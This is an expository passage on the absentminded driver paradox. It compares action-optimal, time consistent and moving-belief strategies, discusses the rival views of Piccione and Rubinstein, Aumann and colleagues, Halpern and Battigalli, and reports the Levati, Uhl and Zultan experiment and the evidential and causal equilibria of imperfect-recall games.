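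Halpern's analysis of the Reflection Principle, a principle from philosophy, helps to explain why a single passenger cannot use the same sum. In the general form Halpern discusses, a person's present probability for something should lie within the range of the probabilities they might have later. The usual argument for this relies on exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence turning up, so that today's probability is an average of tomorrow's. But the passenger's two landmarks overlap on the third road, and he has a 2/3 chance of seeing each, so the chances add up to more than one. With a perfect memory, he would know that he had missed the prize if he saw the mill without having passed the church. His probability would so go up to 1/2 on two roads and down to 0 on the other, for an average of 1/3.

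## Is there one right way to model what a forgetful agent thinks?

Lipman doubts that there is "one true way" to model how a forgetful agent sees his situation. A passenger only has to decide what to believe, but a driver also has to decide how much his choice at an exit determines. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Lipman with an alternative driver who expects his present choice to apply at any later intersection too. This driver continues with probability 4/9 instead of 2/3.

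### A choice that carries over to the next exit

Suppose he has been continuing with probability p, so he gives the first intersection a probability of a = 1/(1 + p). He keeps this belief fixed while he considers a new strategy for the rest of the drive. The best one is (7a − 3)/(6a), and substituting for a turns this into

2/3 − p/2.

A driver used to 2/3 would switch to 1/3, as before. But a driver used to 1/3 would switch to 1/2, and one used to 1/2 would switch to 5/12. The changes get smaller, and the probabilities converge to p = 4/9 (exiting with probability 5/9), the only value the formula leaves unchanged. Piccione and Rubinstein had already found this value in their original paper. It is the driver's only time consistent strategy, meaning that no other strategy, applied now and at any later intersection, looks better to him given his current beliefs.

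From the bar, p = 4/9 has an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19, while the optimal plan, p = 2/3, has one of 4/3. The driver can therefore work out before he sets off that choosing 4/9 loses him about a ninth of what he could have had. Yet if he is on the road with p = 4/9, he would still refuse to switch to 2/3. His probability of being at the first intersection is then 9/13, so his expected payoff is about 1.64 if he keeps to 4/9 and only about 1.54 if he changes to 2/3.

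The driver who expects his choice to carry over chooses a lower p, the probability of continuing, because he counts the loss at the second intersection twice. If a driver raises p slightly, he gains at a rate of 4 − 3p at the first intersection and loses at a rate of 3 at the second, where he ends up at the motel more often instead of at home. He reaches the second intersection with probability p, so the total effect is 4 − 3p − 3p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The driver who expects his choice to carry over counts the loss once because he may be at the second intersection now, and again because he may be at the first and get there later. His total is 4 − 3p − 6p, which is zero at p = 4/9.

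Piccione and Rubinstein warn that their definition presumes the driver could, in principle, commit himself at one intersection to what he will do at the next. They say it is naive of him to expect that commitment to hold if he knows he may revise the plan again when he gets there.

### When the belief moves with the choice

Holding a fixed makes sense if the driver's choice affects only what lies ahead. He might think instead that whatever he picks now, he also picked at any exit he has already passed. Then his belief about where he is changes with each p he considers, and his expected payoff is

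(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p).

The driver's expected payoff is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, where it is about 1.67. Schwarz derives the formula for this payoff in his draft and treats the fixed belief in Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation as an oversight.

The formula averages the payoff over visits to an intersection rather than over drives. It therefore gives the disastrous area less weight than the driver does when planning in the bar, which makes exiting look safer than it is.

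| Rule | What the choice covers | What the driver holds fixed | p | Expected payoff before the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-optimal | This intersection only | His behaviour at the other intersection, and his belief about where he is | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Time consistent | This intersection and any later one | His belief about where he is | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Moving belief | Every intersection on the drive | Neither | 0.53 | 1.28 |

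The comparison changes if the driver cannot randomise. He then has no stable choice under either the action-optimal rule or the time consistent rule. But with a moving belief, he compares a payoff of 0 for always exiting with 1 for always continuing, so he continues, as he planned.

### Who controls the next exit?

Aumann, Hart and Perry consider it an error to assume that the driver at one intersection can control what he does at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein quote them as calling this an "incorrect assumption" and saying that such control would take a "mysterious psychic process".

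Piccione and Rubinstein fully agree with Lipman's objection, and they apply the same phrase to the opposite assumption. They ask what mysterious psychic process leads the driver to think that a change now is a one-off and "no evidence about future behavior", when he will face identical circumstances later. In their original paper, they had already compared the two assumptions and found that both had some intuitive appeal and neither was universally valid.

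Their question is a good one, but it does not lead to 4/9. If the driver's choice is evidence about what he will do at the next exit, it is equally good evidence about what he did at the last one, since the circumstances were identical there too. He should then revise his belief about where he is, which gives 0.53. To get 4/9, his choice must be connected to what he does at the next exit but not to what he did at the last one, as it would be if he had just changed his mind and the change would last. Such a connection is closer to control than to evidence, and Aumann and colleagues say he lacks it.

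The action-optimal rule is also incomplete, because it leaves the driver indifferent between all his options. Schwarz asks how the driver can then be certain that he would choose 2/3. Aumann and colleagues can answer that he planned to in the bar, but Gilboa cannot, because his game has no planning stage.

### The program test

Aumann and colleagues also complained that Piccione and Rubinstein had yet to produce "an explicit scenario that does display a paradox". Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that the demand was fair, and compared it to asking for an actual barber who shaves all and only those who do not shave themselves. But they offered a variant in which the driver's choice carries forward by construction.

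Suppose the driver owns a program that computes the rational strategy for any problem like his. He runs it at each intersection, and after each answer he can type Y or N. If he types Y, the program carries out its answer. If he types N, it erases itself and leaves a simpler program that continues with some stated probability p* at every intersection. A driver who trusts the program should presumably type Y whatever p* is.

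If the program's answer is 2/3 and the driver believes that he typed Y at any earlier exit, he gives the first intersection a probability of 3/5. Typing Y is then worth 8/5, but typing N is worth more for every p* strictly between 0 and 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that only the time consistent strategy passes the test for every p*. (They print this as continuing with probability 5/9, but by their own calculation 5/9 is the probability of exiting.) They add that it is easy to devise a test this strategy fails. One would be to show the driver the same option in the bar with p* = 2/3, where he ought to type N.

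The test answers the charge of wizardry, since typing N determines what happens at the next exit. It is less clear that the test helps the case for 4/9. A driver who would type N sees the question only once per drive, always at the first intersection, because the program erases itself once he types N. Knowing this, he should be certain that he is at the first intersection, where 2/3 is the best strategy and he should type Y. So typing N looks better only to a driver who believes he would type Y. The version without randomising has the same circularity.

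### Two positions in between

Joseph Halpern's paper in the issue uses something close to this inference. In Piccione and Rubinstein's summary, he assumes that a driver who reviews his strategy believes he is doing so at the first intersection. The choice on the road is then the same as the choice in the bar, and the answer is 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find this assumption hard to understand. Perhaps a driver who wants to change his plan can infer that this is his first opportunity, since he would have changed it earlier. But a driver who reviews the plan and keeps it has no such reason to rule out the second intersection. They view the last part of the paper more favorably. There, Halpern proposes a richer model with explicit statements about what the agent knows of his own strategy. Information sets do not record this, and they say that no other paper in the issue tries to enrich the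 model in this way.

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, lets the agent control some of her later choices but not others. In his example, slightly simplified here, a woman sees how a fair coin lands and can stop with a payoff of 2 or go on. If she goes on, she forgets how the coin landed and has to name the side. She gets 5 for correctly saying heads, 6 for correctly saying tails, and nothing if she is wrong. Her best plan is to stop on heads, go on after tails, and then say "tails", which averages 4. But when she sees heads, she would like to go on and say "heads" for 5. This makes the plan time inconsistent by Piccione and Rubinstein's definition.

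Battigalli finds this hard to accept. When she has to name the side, she will have no sign that she departed from the plan, so she will assume that the coin landed tails and give the wrong answer. Battigalli therefore lets her change only her present action and what she would do in situations that the original plan could never have led to. The driver has a single information set, and his plan is certain to lead him to it, so he can change only his present action and has no reason to depart from 2/3.

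Every planning-optimal strategy passes Battigalli's condition, but some worse ones do too. For example, if the woman plans to stop on tails, go on after heads, and say "heads", she averages 3.5 but has no permitted way to improve.

Piccione and Rubinstein reply with a battlefield example. An officer who can see the enemy may be unable to describe the position to the artillery but able to send the order to fire. In the same way, someone may forget a detailed report but remember the conclusion she drew from it. If the woman can keep the word "heads" in mind without remembering why, she can change her plan. The decision tree looks the same whether or not she can do this, which strongly supports Lipman. Battigalli says that the right notion of time consistency depends on how one interprets the situation the tree represents, though he thinks his own notion fits better when a plan also tells the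 agent what to expect.

### What people do at the exits

An experiment can at least show whether people's choices shift between planning and acting. Deck and Sarangi's subjects could randomise between the exits only while driving, because when planning they made a single choice for both. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013) removed this difference in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*. Their 144 students in Jena filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew a ball at each intersection. The students first planned for 56 maps, filling one urn per map. Then they saw each map twice among many others and filled an urn each time.

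The "induced" version applied the two choices to the two exits in order, as Deck and Sarangi had done. Subjects exploited this by continuing more often early in the session. In the "imposed" version, the computer decided at random which choice applied to which exit, so remembering a map did not help.

Every drive included two decisions, even if the first was to exit, in which case the second had no effect. A calculation from the experiment's formulas shows that, under this design, the action-optimal and moving-belief rules both give the same probability on the road as in the plan. The moving-belief rule does so because, with exactly two visits per drive, the average per visit equals the average per drive. Only the time consistent rule predicts a drop, to two-thirds of the planning-optimal probability regardless of the payoffs.

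On the road, the students' average probability of continuing was lower than in the plan on all ten maps where the paradox could arise, in every version, and 37 of the 40 differences were significant at the 10% level. It fell to 69.0% of the planned level in the induced version and 85.1% in the imposed one. The 69.0% is close to two-thirds, but the imposed version was more tightly controlled.

One map had the driver's own payoffs multiplied by ten. Students planned to continue with an average probability between 74% and 80%, depending on the group. When they acted, the two induced groups averaged 44% and 53%, and the two imposed groups averaged 69% and 76%. The 44% is almost exactly 4/9, but this looks like luck because the other three groups were so far from it.

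Some of the results fit none of the rules. Half the students had to guess which exit they were at. In the imposed version their guesses were no better than a coin toss, yet on the driver's map those who guessed the first exit continued with probability 75%, and those who guessed the second with probability 59%. On another map the first exit paid 50, the second 10 and the end of the road 30, so students should always have exited. They planned to continue only 2% of the time but actually continued 23% of the time, as if they were thinking about the second exit, where continuing is better. Levati and colleagues suggest that people sometimes behave as though they knew where they were. This would explain much of the gap between plans and actions without any assumption about control. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people reason like Lipman's driver, though it is good evidence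 that they change their minds on the road.

### Evidential and causal versions

Philosophers and computer scientists now usually describe the dispute in terms of two theories of choice. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what the agent should expect to happen on learning that she has chosen it. Causal decision theory considers only what the act would cause. If the driver reasons evidentially, choosing a probability p at one exit is evidence that she chooses the same p at every other exit.

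In Schwarz's draft, this reasoning gives 0.53 only when combined with the frequency rule for beliefs. With z-consistent beliefs, which leave the probability of each route unchanged, the expected payoff is again 4p − 3p² and the driver keeps to 2/3. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, pairs each of the two belief rules with each of the two decision theories and finds that all four combinations give different solutions.

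In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to treat a change of action under absentmindedness, and they define an equilibrium for each view. In an evidential equilibrium, no player can gain by changing her action at every point in an information set, while in a causal equilibrium, no player can gain by changing it at only one point. The evidential version gives the driver as much control as the moving-belief rule does, but it gives a different answer, 2/3, because Tewolde and colleagues measure the gain from the start of the game. The driver has only one information set, so changing his action throughout it means changing his whole plan, and no plan is better than 2/3 when judged from the bar.

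The driver departs from the plan when he controls his choice at both exits and uses the frequency rule to calculate his payoff from his position on the road. Control over both exits alone does not make him depart from it.

Tewolde and colleagues defend measuring from the start because it suits AI agents and teams, whose choices should serve the result of the whole game. They allow that measuring from the road may suit people, who care about how things go for their present selves. They also see a technical advantage, since a player who measures from the start needs no beliefs about information sets she will never reach.

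The choice between the two equilibria still matters in other games. In one of their examples, the driver has three exits. Home is at the third and worth 6, and every other outcome is worth 0. Always exiting is a causal equilibrium, because continuing just once would take the driver to the second exit, which is also worth 0. It is not an evidential equilibrium, because tossing a fair coin at every exit would be worth 3/4. However, Lambert and colleagues proved that a causal equilibrium always exists, while some games with several players have no evidential equilibrium. Causal equilibria are also easier to compute in games with one player.

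The two equilibria are the same when there is no absentmindedness. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) uses both and also notes this. In their 2026 work on algorithms, Tewolde and colleagues handle absentmindedness with causal decision theory and a belief rule chosen to be compatible with that theory.
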